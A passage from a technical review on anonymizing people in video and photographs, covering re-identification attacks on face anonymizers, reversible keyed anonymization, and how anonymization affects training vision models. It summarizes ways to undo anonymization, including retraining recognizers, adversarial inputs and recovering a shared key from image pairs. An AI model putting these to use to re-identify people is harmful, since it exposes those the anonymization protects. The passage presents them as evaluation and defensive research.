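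One of the methods that failed came with a mathematical privacy guarantee. DP Snow turns a random half of the pixels grey. Each grey pixel has eight neighbours, and the chance that all of them are grey too is

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

so an attacker can fill in nearly every gap from the pixels beside it. The proof behind DP Snow limits how well anyone can distinguish two pictures that differ in one pixel. It says nothing about distinguishing two people.

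Four methods resisted the attack, and the recognizers never identified more than 15% of the faces restored from them. Two of these, CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy (the face-only predecessor of DeepPrivacy2), generate a new face. The other two are variants of k-Same, which average the face with nine similar ones. Todt and colleagues conclude that a method has to remove or replace the identifying information, because a network can often recover what a filter has only obscured.

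Even so, 15% would be about 45 times the chance rate. Against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and one of the k-Same variants, a recognizer trained on anonymized faces did better than the two-step reversal attack. The team suspects that a wrongly reconstructed face confuses a recognizer more than a missing face does. A builder who replaces faces with generated ones therefore has to test both attacks.

The attacker also has to train on the right anonymization method. When the team blurred the test faces, the attack worked best after training on the same blur. It worked less well the more the strength of the training blur differed from the real one, and worse still after training on noise or pixelation. The choice of training faces mattered much less. For most methods, a network trained only on computer-generated faces still worked on the real celebrities, so an attacker doesn't need real photographs.

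The faces in the test were large and sharp, which helped the attacker. But the team kept the network simple so they could understand it, and trained it to match pixels rather than identity, so a more specialized attack could do better. The test also covered only single photographs, whereas a video gives an attacker many views of the same face.

### Newer face methods

A more recent face anonymizer for images and video also holds up better against ordinary attacks than adapted ones. *FIVA* (Rosberg, Aksoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a recognizer set to accept one false match in 1,000 found no true matches in the system's output. It also shows that an attacker who collects enough of that output can train a network to reverse the anonymization, and that the same attack works on two similar methods. All three methods steer the new face towards a chosen identity, which apparently leaves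 a regular pattern that a network can learn.

The team tried several kinds of noise to disrupt such attacks. *Face De-Identification*, an online demonstration by Felix Rosberg, offers a stronger defence that adds noise to mask any remaining trace of identity and uses a diffusion model to redraw the face. According to the page, without this defence users can expect face recognition to match the reconstructed face to the original.

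An attacker can also interfere before the anonymization. FIVA uses a face recognizer to measure the identity it has to change. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, altered the input pictures so that this recognizer misread them. When they designed the alterations with FIVA's own recognizer, the share of anonymized faces that still matched the real person rose from 0.2% to 20%. It rose to as much as 9% when they used a different but similar recognizer, and to about 2% with a dissimilar one. Retraining FIVA's recognizer on altered pictures and smoothing the input reduced the problem considerably.

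This matters more for live systems than for datasets, because anyone who can alter a builder's footage before anonymization can usually keep a copy. The researchers point out that real conditions might also disturb a recognizer. Some of their alterations imitated snow and fog, but they optimized the patterns to cause errors, so ordinary weather would probably cause fewer.

### Faces that can be restored on purpose

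Some anonymizers are reversible by design, for instance so that investigators can later recover a face from surveillance footage. *G2Face* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), one of the two frame-by-frame methods in the earlier comparison of face steadiness, hides the original identity in the anonymized picture, where a second network can extract it and rebuild the face. The paper calls the hidden information a password, but the user doesn't have to supply one.

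Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, require a secret key. They run a diffusion model backwards to turn the face into a grid of random-looking numbers z. The key determines a list r of plus and minus ones, which flips the signs of some of those numbers:

z′ = r · z

If z is (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) and r is (−1, −1, 1), then z′ is (−0.8, 1.2, 0.5). The flipped numbers look just as random, so the model turns them into another realistic face. Applying r again restores the original numbers, because each entry of r multiplied by itself is 1.

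The team measured how often two face recognizers accepted a picture as the right person, at a setting that allowed at most one false match in 1,000:

| Picture | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| G2Face, anonymized | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| G2Face, restored | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| Keyed method, anonymized | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Keyed method, restored with the right key | 70.5% | 70.2% |

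The two methods are about equally private against an off-the-shelf attacker. But G2Face's code is public, so anyone who downloads a dataset anonymized with it could restore most of the faces. With the keyed method, changing a single bit of the 128-bit key made recovery fail completely.

Labarbarie and colleagues tested random and slightly wrong keys, but an attacker who has pairs of original and anonymized faces might not need to guess the key. If a builder used one key for the whole dataset, the attacker could convert a single pair into numbers and see which signs differ. That would reveal r, or a good approximation of it, for the part of the picture the face covers, and the same r would work on every other face. Using a separate key for each face would prevent this.

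A stolen key would also undo the protection. Under the EU ruling on pseudonymized data, the footage remains personal data for whoever holds the key. A builder who only wants to train a model doesn't need the original faces, so a reversible method adds risk without any benefit.

### Full-body video

None of the three full-body video papers of 2026 tested against an adaptive attacker. Sun and colleagues write that anonymized video must not be re-identifiable "by any means", but they tested ReGenHuman only with existing recognition systems. No later study appears to have run such a test.

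The Fantômas results suggest that reversal would recover little from these methods, because they generate new people instead of filtering the original ones. Retraining looks like the greater danger. ReGenHuman often keeps the colour of a jacket, but the clothes-changing recognizer that Sun and colleagues used has learned to ignore clothing. A recognizer trained on ReGenHuman's output could learn to rely on the jacket and ignore the generated face.

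MOSAIC's gender rule could also help an attacker who retrains the recognizer. An ordinary recognizer is less likely to match an invented man with a real woman, but retraining could teach it to favor such matches.

Researchers have twice come close to testing an attacker who adapts to the anonymization. In the ceiling-camera study, they trained a gait recognizer on DeepPrivacy2's output, and Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a re-identification network on StablePrivacy's. Using the re-identification network to match anonymized pedestrians to their originals would be an easy first test.

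### Whether such attackers assume too much

A builder might object that nobody will go to this trouble, and that the attacker in these studies has advantages a real one would lack. The best argument for this objection is that Todt and colleagues gave the attacker clear photographs of all 300 people. Someone who downloads a million clips of strangers has no such list of candidates, and finding one of those strangers among everyone with a photograph online is much harder.

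In a workplace, the attacker may need only the factory's staff directory, and a colleague knows everyone on the shift. Hanisch argues that privacy tests should use small groups because details such as a device number can narrow the candidates before recognition begins. Hanisch's experiments also confirmed that people are harder to anonymize in smaller groups.

The objection that attackers won't know the method is weaker, because dataset papers usually name the tool and an attacker unsure of the settings can try several. Keeping the settings secret helps only until they leak. Random choices the builder never records, such as MOSAIC's choice of outfit, protect better because there is nothing to leak. But MOSAIC's random choices depend on a fixed random seed, which the paper gives for the generation step, so a builder should use a secret seed instead and then delete that seed.

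The EDPB's draft guidelines also warn against assuming that nobody has a motive to attack. Only one person has to train a successful attack network, because anyone else can then use it. The builder of a public dataset can't recall copies when a better attack appears. But the builder already has the originals, the anonymization tool and the anonymized clips, so could run these attacks before release more easily than any outsider could afterwards.

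## Training and testing vision models on anonymized video

A method that resists these attacks is still no use to a developer if models can't learn from the video it produces. Researchers have two main ways to measure how much anonymization impairs learning, and each measures something different.

Some researchers train a model on anonymized video and test it on ordinary video to see whether invented workers can replace real ones in a training set. Others run a model already trained on ordinary video on anonymized clips, without retraining it, to see whether existing software can still label or search them. Some combine the two by training and testing on the same kind of anonymized video. That suits a surveillance camera that anonymizes everything it records, but it reveals little about how a model would perform in a robot that works beside real people.

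### Training on altered people, testing on real ones

The largest losses in the first design come from photographs. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, used street scenes from Cityscapes, driving scenes from BDD100K and everyday photographs from COCO. They blurred faces or bodies, painted them grey, or used their own tool, DeepPrivacy2, to replace them. They trained each model three times on the altered pictures, tested it on unaltered ones and averaged the results.

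The scores are average precision, as used in object detection, and range from 0 to 100. A model scores well if it finds most of the people and few of its confident detections are wrong.

| Training pictures | Cityscapes, outlining people | BDD100K, outlining people | COCO, locating joints and facial points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
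| Faces painted over | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Faces generated | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies painted over | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Bodies generated | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Hiding faces made almost no difference in the traffic scenes, where people are mostly small. In COCO, people often face the camera, and blurring their faces lowered the model's score by nearly 12 points. The hidden eyes and noses can't explain the whole drop, because the model also got worse at finding people. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person, so it misses some people whose faces aren't blurred.

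With blurred or painted bodies, the models missed nearly everyone. Generated bodies recovered more than half of the loss from blurring on Cityscapes but less than a fifth on COCO. Part of the remaining loss came from the generator, which draws every body at one fixed size and does badly when the person in the picture is much smaller. Leaving people of fewer than about 1,000 pixels unaltered raised the BDD100K score from 12.8 to 19.9. Matching each generated person's brightness and colour to the surroundings raised the Cityscapes score from 20.3 to 21.5.

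The scores for whole-body anonymization may be too high because the models still saw some real people during training. The researchers could not replace people in crowds, since the annotations did not outline them individually.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same design for video. They trained an action recognizer on UCF101, about 13,000 clips of 101 actions, and tested it on real clips. In a second experiment, they blacked out everything except the people. The table gives the share of clips the recognizer classified correctly.

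| Training video | With scenery | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 77.9% | 55.7% |
| StablePrivacy | 77.5% | 58.0% |

When the background is visible, both methods seem to barely lower the recognizer's score, and the 0.4-point difference between them is too small to mean much. Without the background, the score drops by about 6 points with StablePrivacy and more than 8 with DeepPrivacy2. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the recognizer can often rely on the background, for instance by predicting golf or cricket from a green field, which both methods leave unchanged.

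A simple model shows how this hides the loss. Suppose the scenery alone gives away the action in a share s of the clips, and in the rest the recognizer has to rely on the person and is right with probability p. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) · p

For the original video, p is 0.641 and the accuracy is 0.813, which makes s about 0.48, so only about half of any damage to the people would show up in the overall score. The formula predicts a loss of 3.2 points for StablePrivacy, where the measured loss was 3.8, and 4.4 points for DeepPrivacy2, where it was 3.4. These predictions are about the right size but not exact, partly because blacking out the background can also remove a golf club or a ball.

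In a factory, the scenery is much less useful for identifying an action. A worker tightens and loosens bolts at the same bench, so a model has to tell the two apart from the hands and the tool. The results without scenery are therefore a better guide for the factory clip, although the actions in UCF101 are much easier to tell apart than tightening and loosening a bolt.

DeepPrivacy2's flicker did not ruin action recognition, even with the background removed. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that consistency over time matters little for this task, though it matters a good deal for training re-identification models. On a 15% sample of the clips with the background removed, the recognizer scored 40.5% after training on the originals, 35.7% with StablePrivacy and 33.1% with DeepPrivacy2. A method can still be too crude for the task, as the recognizer scored only 22.9% with StreamV2V, a general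 video restyling tool.

An average over many categories can hide a loss in the same way as scenery. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained a model to find, outline and follow objects in YouTube-VIS 2019, a collection of short videos with 40 categories of objects and animals. These scores are again average precision:

| Training video | All categories | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.2 | 44.2 |
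| DeepPrivacy2 | 27.6 | 34.4 |
| StablePrivacy | 27.3 | 34.8 |
| Simple Stable Diffusion baseline | 29.9 | 32.0 |

Both anonymization methods lowered the model's score on people by almost a quarter. With one method, the overall score fell by less than a point, because people are only one of the 40 categories and a loss of 10 points there lowers the average by just 0.25. With the other, a simple baseline that generates each frame separately and pastes in the new person, the overall score was higher than with the original video. The researchers attribute this to small gains in categories that the anonymization did not alter.

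This test is also a poor guide to scenes with several workers. Of the 3,471 training videos, 647 contained a person and only 27 contained more than one, so the model had little chance to learn to detect people separately. The model also started from a detector already trained on other pictures. If those included real people, as they usually do, a model trained from scratch on anonymized video could lose more performance.

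### Whether more realistic people make better training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether a better generator would produce more useful training data than crude bodies do. They used Wan2.2-Animate, a recent video generator from the same family as the one in ReGenHuman. An image generator, FLUX.2, invented a person, and Wan2.2-Animate replaced the original person with the invented one in 200 UCF101 videos. The new people were sharp and steady.

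For each method, they reported the accuracy of a recognizer trained on its output and the Fréchet inception distance between the altered people and the originals. This distance compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

| Training video | Distance from the original people | Actions recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 37.8% |
| StablePrivacy | 31.1 | 35.5% |
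| Simple Stable Diffusion baseline | 48.6 | 34.8% |
| Wan2.2-Animate | 57.8 | 32.4% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 33.3 | 30.1% |

Wan2.2-Animate produced sharper people than StablePrivacy but worse training data. The team thinks this is because Wan2.2-Animate inserts someone who looks unlike anybody in the original collection, while StablePrivacy redraws a person in the style of the video. That can't be the full explanation, since DeepPrivacy2's people were nearly as close to the originals as StablePrivacy's, yet training on them gave the lowest accuracy of all.

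The difference is also small and could easily be chance. All five percentages fit a test set of 259 clips, which would mean 92 right answers for StablePrivacy and 84 for Wan2.2-Animate. The safer conclusion is that sharpness alone doesn't make anonymized video good for training, so a builder can't choose a method by looking at the output.

The photograph experiments suggest that some kinds of quality do matter. Limiting a generator to more typical people can improve the quality of its images but reduces their variety. When Hukkelås and Lindseth did this with DeepPrivacy2, the Cityscapes score for people rose from 18.6 to 20.3, so the model did better with better-drawn bodies even though they were less varied.

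### Showing anonymized video to a trained model

Sun and colleagues used the second design to test ReGenHuman. They showed eight frames of each clip to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model they did not retrain, and asked it multiple-choice questions. For two of the three video collections, the questions were about what the person was doing, which objects they were using, and how they were handling those objects. The third collection, NExT-QA, has its own questions about everyday videos.

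| Video shown | HOIGen-1M (handling objects) | NExT-QA (everyday) | MedVideoCap (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Face blur (EgoBlur) | 86.9% | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Whole-body blur | 81.3% | 72.9% | 85.3% |
| Pixelation | 78.2% | 73.8% | 85.1% |
| Blackout | 73.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 73.1% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| ReGenHuman (StructHuman) | 82.4% | 75.4% | 85.2% |
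| ReGenHuman (StructAll) | 81.8% | 75.9% | 84.7% |

Blurring faces caused no loss that the test could detect. The HOIGen-1M percentages are consistent with a test of 3,000 questions, so the apparent gain of half a point comes from about 15 questions.

Even with every person painted black, the model answered 73.5% of the HOIGen-1M questions correctly, presumably by relying on the objects, the room and the person's outline, or by ruling out unlikely answers. Compared with unedited video, painting people black lowered accuracy by only 13 points on HOIGen-1M and 5 on NExT-QA. ReGenHuman's 4-point loss on HOIGen-1M is therefore nearly a third of the loss from painting people black.

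Although DeepPrivacy2 draws complete people, it scored slightly lower on HOIGen-1M than painting people black. A badly drawn hand can give false information about the action, whereas black paint only removes information.

ReGenHuman's advantage over plain whole-body blur is small. It was 1 point ahead on HOIGen-1M and 2.5 points ahead on NExT-QA. On the medical videos, the percentages are consistent with blurring getting 1,279 of 1,500 questions right and ReGenHuman getting 1,278. The case for ReGenHuman over blur therefore depends on how much better it hides people and on whether its output makes better training data, which these results do not test.

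The test may also favour ReGenHuman. On HOIGen-1M and MedVideoCap, the questions come from the same captions used to prompt the generator. If a caption mentions a woman pouring tea, the generator is prompted to show tea being poured, and "pouring tea" is the right answer. This would help explain why StructAll, which replaces the entire background, scored almost as well as StructHuman. NExT-QA's questions don't come from the captions, and ReGenHuman's lead over blur was largest there, so the overlap isn't its only advantage. But a Qwen3-VL-8B model wrote the NExT-QA captions from the original videos, so the generator may have been drawing what much the same model as the one being tested had already recognized.

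These scores can't replace a training test. The frozen model lost only about 5 points when the people were blurred, because it had learned from real people and could interpret blurred ones. The models that Hukkelås and Lindseth trained on blurred bodies could hardly find real people. The tasks differ, but the comparison shows why anyone who wants to release training data shouldn't rely on question-answering scores.

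A frozen model's poor score can make anonymized data look less useful for training than it is. In *Exploring AI-based Anonymization of Industrial Image and Video Data*, Triess, Leitritz and Jauch (2024) ran ready-made software on 14 recordings from an office, a laboratory and a factory, about 21,000 frames in total. After pixelation, the person detector failed on almost every frame. But when Abdulaziz and colleagues compared 11 methods by training a new detector on each altered version of their photographs, pixelation caused only a moderate loss. The two teams may have used different block sizes, but retraining probably explains much of the difference, since a detector can learn what a pixelated person looks like.

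Triess and colleagues found that with either blurring or DeepPrivacy2, the action recognizer's output matched its output on the original video in about 60% of frames. Because this figure measures agreement with the original output, a frame counted as correct even if the recognizer made the same mistake on both versions, but a single extra or missing action made the whole frame count as wrong.

### Avatars and anomaly detection

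The main direct test of avatars uses surveillance video. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared the original videos behind their dataset, AUCF-Crime, with its four anonymized versions, in which people are blurred, blacked out, encrypted or covered with painted avatars. A network already trained on ordinary videos of human actions turned every 16 frames into features. Four anomaly detectors then learned from those features which parts of a video were unusual. The researchers appear to have tested each detector on the same version of the footage it was trained on.

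The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Original | Blur | Masking | Encryption | Avatars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| UR-DMU | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| BN-WVAD | 83.6% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
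| PEL4VAD | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

Avatars lowered the AUC of all four detectors, but only by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Most anomalies in this collection are large events such as fights and explosions, and an avatar keeps a person's outline, pose and movement.

The loss is somewhat larger on other measures. Within the videos that contain an anomaly, where the detector has to find the right moment, avatars lowered the AUC by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Average precision fell by 0.4 to 3.9 points, and for PEL4VAD it went from 31.1% to 27.1%. But avatars reduced false alarms for every detector, most of all for MGFN, from 19.0% to 8.7%.

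In three cases anonymization raised the AUC. MGFN gained 1.0 point from encryption and 0.4 from blurring, and BN-WVAD gained 1.0 from masking. The researchers don't take these gains as a sign of better detection. MGFN picks out moments whose features have large values, and the noise from encryption changes those values. BN-WVAD detects departures from an average, and gaps in the masks produce many such departures in normal footage. Its false alarm rate with masking was 99.65%, which would make it useless as an alarm. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how the scores rank against each other, not on the alarm threshold.

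Differences of a point may not mean much here. When the pair ran MGFN on the original videos, they got 80.2%, while its developers had reported 87.0%. That gap is larger than the effect of any anonymization in the table. UR-DMU's average precision was 30.2% on the original videos, against a published 35.6%, and rose to 35.5% with blurring. A bad run on the original videos is a more likely explanation for that rise than blurring making crimes easier to detect.

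Encryption did the clearest damage, lowering the other three detectors' scores by 2.3 to 4.5 points. Scores for UR-DMU and PEL4VAD fell most on assault, shoplifting and vandalism. Abdulaziz and Bondarev think the flickering noise hides the subtle changes between frames that reveal these crimes. A shoplifter pocketing an item is a much smaller event than an explosion.

The small losses from blurring and masking also depend on how closely the masks follow the body. Earlier researchers covered the whole rectangle around each person, which hides the person's posture and part of the scene. Abdulaziz and Bondarev covered only the person's outline, which kept more information for the detectors and for anyone trying to identify the person. Asres and colleagues adjusted the strength of the filter to each person's size and also report no severe loss in anomaly detection.

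These results are encouraging for a camera that shows a security guard only avatars, but they don't measure how well a model trained on avatars would work on real people. The features also came from a network already trained on real people, so the detectors didn't have to learn human movement from avatars alone.

In a comparison on photographs by Abdulaziz and colleagues, detectors trained on either painted avatars or synthetic people found people nearly as well as detectors trained on the original pictures. Detectors trained on standard 3D avatars did moderately worse, in the same range as those trained on blurred, pixelated or masked people. This is a rough measure, because the labels came from another detector rather than human annotators. Finding a person in a picture is also an easy task, and obvious cartoon figures are good enough for training a model to do it.

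Objects near people can also become harder to detect. The team found that this happened with bicycles and motorcycles, which riders partly cover, while airplanes, buses and traffic lights became slightly easier to detect. Hukkelås and Lindseth saw something similar when they trained a model that didn't need to find people. Replacing bodies lowered its scores for bicycles and riders but left those for cars, buses, trucks and trains unchanged. In the factory clip, the cable and the tools in the woman's hands could become harder to detect.

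### Faces, hands and small details

The overall scores average over many actions, most of which a model can recognize from the body or the scene. Performance drops mainly in tasks that depend on seeing the face, the hands or fine details of appearance.

In *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection*, Ren, Lee and Ryoo (2018) trained and tested a detector on video with masked faces and on video from their own anonymizer, then compared the results for each of ten everyday actions. The anonymizer learns to change a face so that a recognition network misidentifies the person, while an action detector trained alongside it penalizes changes that hide the action. The table gives average precision for eight of the actions and the mean for all ten.

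| Action | Original | Faces masked | Learned anonymizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the harmonica | 73.9 | 21.3 | 55.3 |
| Brushing teeth | 51.3 | 15.2 | 33.1 |
| Applying lip make-up | 92.3 | 67.1 | 89.2 |
| Drinking | 31.2 | 6.6 | 22.9 |
| Phoning | 51.5 | 27.8 | 46.5 |
| Cleaning windows | 27.9 | 26.6 | 32.6 |
| Ironing | 75.3 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Cleaning the floor | 76.7 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Mean of all ten | 56.9 | 38.9 | 52.3 |

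Masking the face left the detector almost unable to detect drinking but did not affect its detection of floor cleaning. This is partly because the mask also hid objects near the mouth. The team enlarged each face box by 60% to cover most of the head, which was large enough to hide a harmonica, a toothbrush or the rim of a glass as well.

The learned anonymizer recovered most of the loss, because it changes the face without removing everything around it. A mild blur did nearly as well, with a mean of 52.0, but left faces easier to recognize. Even with the learned anonymizer, scores fell 18 points on brushing teeth and on playing the harmonica.

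Photographs show the same pattern. Hukkelås and Lindseth describe earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which blurring faces had little effect overall but slightly lowered accuracy for objects that appear with faces, such as face masks. Anyone who blurs faces should therefore check the few categories that involve the face, because the average will probably look fine.

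The best evidence on hands comes from the factory recordings of Triess and colleagues. DeepPrivacy2 preserved body posture well. In pictures of one machine, taken steeply from above, the estimated body points moved less than 17 pixels on average, compared with up to 238 after blurring. But closed or bent hands looked wrong, and the worktop between the hands and the body was smeared. This did no harm when workers sorted large parts, but when they did precision work, such as driving in a screw, a viewer could no longer tell what their hands were doing. The team concludes that DeepPrivacy2 suits recordings of coarse work but not of precise hand movements.

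Newer generators may draw hands better than DeepPrivacy2, but the tests of StablePrivacy and ReGenHuman are too coarse to show whether they do. A clip can keep the label "assembling" and the answer "she is holding a cable" even if the generated fingers pass through the plug. In StablePrivacy's own tests, the choice of method mattered most for fine appearance, since its lead over other methods was clearest in re-identification.

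For the factory clip, a more useful test would train one model on the original clips and another on the anonymized ones. It would then test both on new, unaltered clips of real workers to compare how well they detect whether the cable is fully in its socket. If the model trained on anonymized clips did much worse, the builder could leave the woman's real hands in the video and replace the rest of her. That would keep the detail the task needs, but also her hand movements, which can help identify her.

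## Pre-training video models without real faces or real people

Most of the strangers in a video model's training data appear in the pre-training videos. A factory could ask forty workers for permission to fine-tune a model on their clips, but nobody can ask everyone who appears in hundreds of thousands of web videos. A developer might therefore hide or remove the people in the pre-training videos, then fine-tune on footage of people who have consented. This works only if a network can learn good general features from video without identifiable people. The training tests described so far don't show whether it can, because researchers anonymized data for one task at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with StablePrivacy.

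### Removing real people and adding rendered ones

In the fullest test, reported in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a network on two sets of video. Each set had 150 action classes, with 1,000 clips per class. The first set came from Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips of human actions. The team cut the people out of every frame and filled the gaps with background. The second set showed computer-rendered people.

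Pre-training had two stages. In the first, the network learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the person-free Kinetics clips. The team cut 16 frames into 1,568 blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and hid 90% of them. From the roughly 157 that remained, the network had to predict the pixels of the rest. If H is the set of hidden blocks, v_i the true pixels of block i and y_i the prediction, training reduces the average squared error over the blocks in H:

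L = (1 / |H|) · Σ |v_i − y_i|²

To do this well, a network has to learn what scenes look like and how they change. It needs no labels.

In the second stage, the network learned to name the action in both the person-free and the rendered clips. The person-free clips kept their original labels, so the network might have to recognize basketball from an empty court. The team calls the whole procedure Privacy-Preserving MAE-Align, or PPMA.

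For comparison, the team ran the same two stages on the original Kinetics clips and on the rendered clips alone. They tested all three networks on six real-video datasets. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of clips classified correctly after fine-tuning, and the second is for linear probing.

| Test videos | Real people | PPMA | Rendered people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 (varied YouTube actions) | 93.3 / 91.4 | 92.5 / 88.4 | 88.7 / 76.6 |
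| HMDB51 (mostly film clips) | 73.4 / 69.5 | 71.2 / 64.9 | 69.7 / 59.7 |
| Mini-SSV2 (hands using objects) | 68.8 / 37.4 | 67.8 / 34.9 | 64.3 / 26.0 |
| Diving48 (competitive dives) | 66.3 / 19.9 | 64.0 / 21.9 | 61.1 / 16.7 |
| IkeaFA (furniture assembly) | 72.0 / 58.3 | 67.9 / 57.7 | 67.3 / 57.7 |
| UAV-Human (people filmed from drones) | 34.9 / 13.9 | 38.5 / 19.3 | 36.1 / 20.6 |
| Average | 68.1 / 48.4 | 67.0 / 47.9 | 64.5 / 42.9 |

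On average, PPMA came within 1.1 points of pre-training on real people after fine-tuning, and within about half a point in linear probing. These averages overstate how well PPMA usually did, because a large gain on the drone videos offsets losses on other tests. After fine-tuning, PPMA did worse on all five other tests, by 2.1 points on average. On HMDB51, it scored 2.2 points lower after fine-tuning and 4.6 points lower in linear probing. On Diving48, it scored higher in linear probing but lower after fine-tuning.

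Furniture assembly is the closest of the six to the factory clip, and PPMA had its largest fine-tuning loss there, 4.1 points. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 168 clips, in which case the difference would be seven clips.

PPMA also had more training data, because its second stage used both sets of clips, twice as many as the network trained on real people had. A version that used only the person-free Kinetics clips in both stages gives a fairer measure of the effect of removing people. It scored 65.6% after fine-tuning and 42.4% in linear probing, so removing the people lowered the scores by 2.5 and 6.0 points. Adding the rendered people recovered most of that loss. Zhong and colleagues didn't try adding the rendered people to the original Kinetics clips, which might have scored higher still.

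### What scenes and movement contribute

A network learns different things from person-free and rendered clips. In a person-free clip, the background can still help it recognize the action, as a swimming pool without swimmers does for swimming. In rendered clips, the background has little to do with the action, so the network has to rely on movement.

The team tested this by keeping the first stage the same and changing the clips in the second. In linear probing on the drone videos, the network scored 10.6% with person-free clips and 20.8% with rendered ones. The network trained on real people scored only 13.9%, perhaps because Kinetics scenery helps little with people seen from the air. On UCF101, where the setting often reveals the action, the network scored 84.5% with person-free clips and 81.9% with rendered ones. Using both raised the score to 88.4%.

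Another experiment blended two networks that differed only in the second stage. If w_scene holds the weights learned from person-free clips and w_motion those learned from rendered clips, the blend is

w = (1 − β) · w_scene + β · w_motion

The team learned β during training for each test. It was 14% for UCF101 and 22% for HMDB51, but 66% for hands using objects, 72% for furniture assembly, 76% for diving and 83% for the drone videos. A model for the factory would probably also need movement more than scenery. The blend was useful for diagnosis, but its average in linear probing was 47.8%, about the same as PPMA's.

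The small loss after fine-tuning says less about people than it seems to. Yu, Chen and Gandelsman (2024), in *Learning Video Representations without Natural Videos*, pre-trained networks on moving shapes and then tested them on UCF101:

| Pre-training video | Fine-tuned | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 8.9% |
| Static circles | 67.8% | 13.2% |
| Moving circles | 85.2% | 15.5% |
| Accelerating shapes with artificial textures | 90.2% | 25.2% |
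| UCF101 itself | 91.3% | 48.0% |

Textured shapes gave 97% of the benefit of real video after fine-tuning, but only about 42% in linear probing. The shapes contain no information about people, so a good fine-tuned score doesn't show that pre-training taught a network anything about people. The 6-point loss in linear probing is therefore a better guide to what the features lost when people were removed from the training video.

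For a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway, the distinction may not matter much. On the larger Kinetics-400 collection, Yu and colleagues reached 79.1% by pre-training on moving pieces of photographs, compared with 80.7% for real video and 68.8% for no pre-training. *Data Collection-free Masked Video Modeling* (2024), which uses only synthetic images, also reports lower results than with pre-training on Kinetics-400.

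### Whether the training was free of real people

Three reviewers checked 600 of Zhong and colleagues' person-free clips, four from each class. The software had removed everyone from 96.3% of them. In the other clips, about 22, the people who remained were too small or too hard to distinguish in a crowd for the reviewers to identify.

At that rate, about 5,500 of the 150,000 clips would still show someone. The reviewers found no identifiable person in 600 clips, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 750 clips in the full set. They judged by eye, and the team reports no test with a recognition system. The team acknowledges that the filling sometimes left a person's outline, which could reveal body shape or age.

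The rendered people raise a different problem, which is that their movements may come from real people. Animators often make such figures move using motion recorded from actors or estimated from video. Zhong and colleagues name the three collections that supplied their rendered clips, ElderSim, SURREACT and PHAV, but don't say where the movements came from. If they came from real people, the figures may still walk the way those people do, and "without real humans" would be true only of the pixels. The problem would matter less if those people had agreed to be recorded.

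The title also describes only pre-training. All six test collections show real people, including 14 actors in the furniture videos and 119 people in the drone videos, and the networks learned from these videos during fine-tuning. Training on them is much easier to defend than training on videos of strangers from YouTube, because a developer can ask 14 actors for consent.

Zhong and colleagues did start from random weights, so no people entered through earlier training. Many video networks start from weights trained on ordinary photographs, which can show people even if the videos don't. A more recent method, *SMILE* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem. It pastes moving objects onto videos and trains a network to predict features from CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, instead of predicting pixels. In linear probing on Kinetics-400, it scored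 56.2%, against 20.7% for a standard pixel-predicting network. The team reports that the method also learns strong features when the objects move over black frames or noise. A network trained that way never trains on a video of a person, but it copies the features of CLIP, whose training pictures almost certainly included many people.

### Sign language, where the face carries grammar

Many actions are recognizable without a face, but signing often isn't. Eyebrow, mouth and head movements can mark a question or a negation, and some signs differ only in what the mouth does. Gueuwou, Du and colleagues (2024) write in *SignMusketeers* that the British Sign Language signs for "God" and "boss" differ mainly in where the signer looks.

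In *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale*, Rust, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how blurring signers' faces affects translation. They chose blurring partly because earlier research suggested that signers struggle to understand videos in which avatars or synthetic people replace the signer. They tested it on DailyMoth-70h, about 70 hours of American Sign Language news presented by one man. They first trained a video network to reconstruct hidden parts of the clips, then froze it and trained a second network to turn its features into English.

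They tried each stage with both clear and blurred faces, and always tested on clear ones. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. BLEURT uses a trained network to score how close the translation is to the reference, and its scores tend to agree better with human judgments.

| Faces in pre-training | Faces in translation training | BLEU | BLEURT |
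|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 28.8 | 51.7 |
| Clear | Blurred | 28.1 | 51.4 |
| Blurred | Clear | 28.2 | 51.0 |
| Blurred | Blurred | 27.5 | 50.4 |

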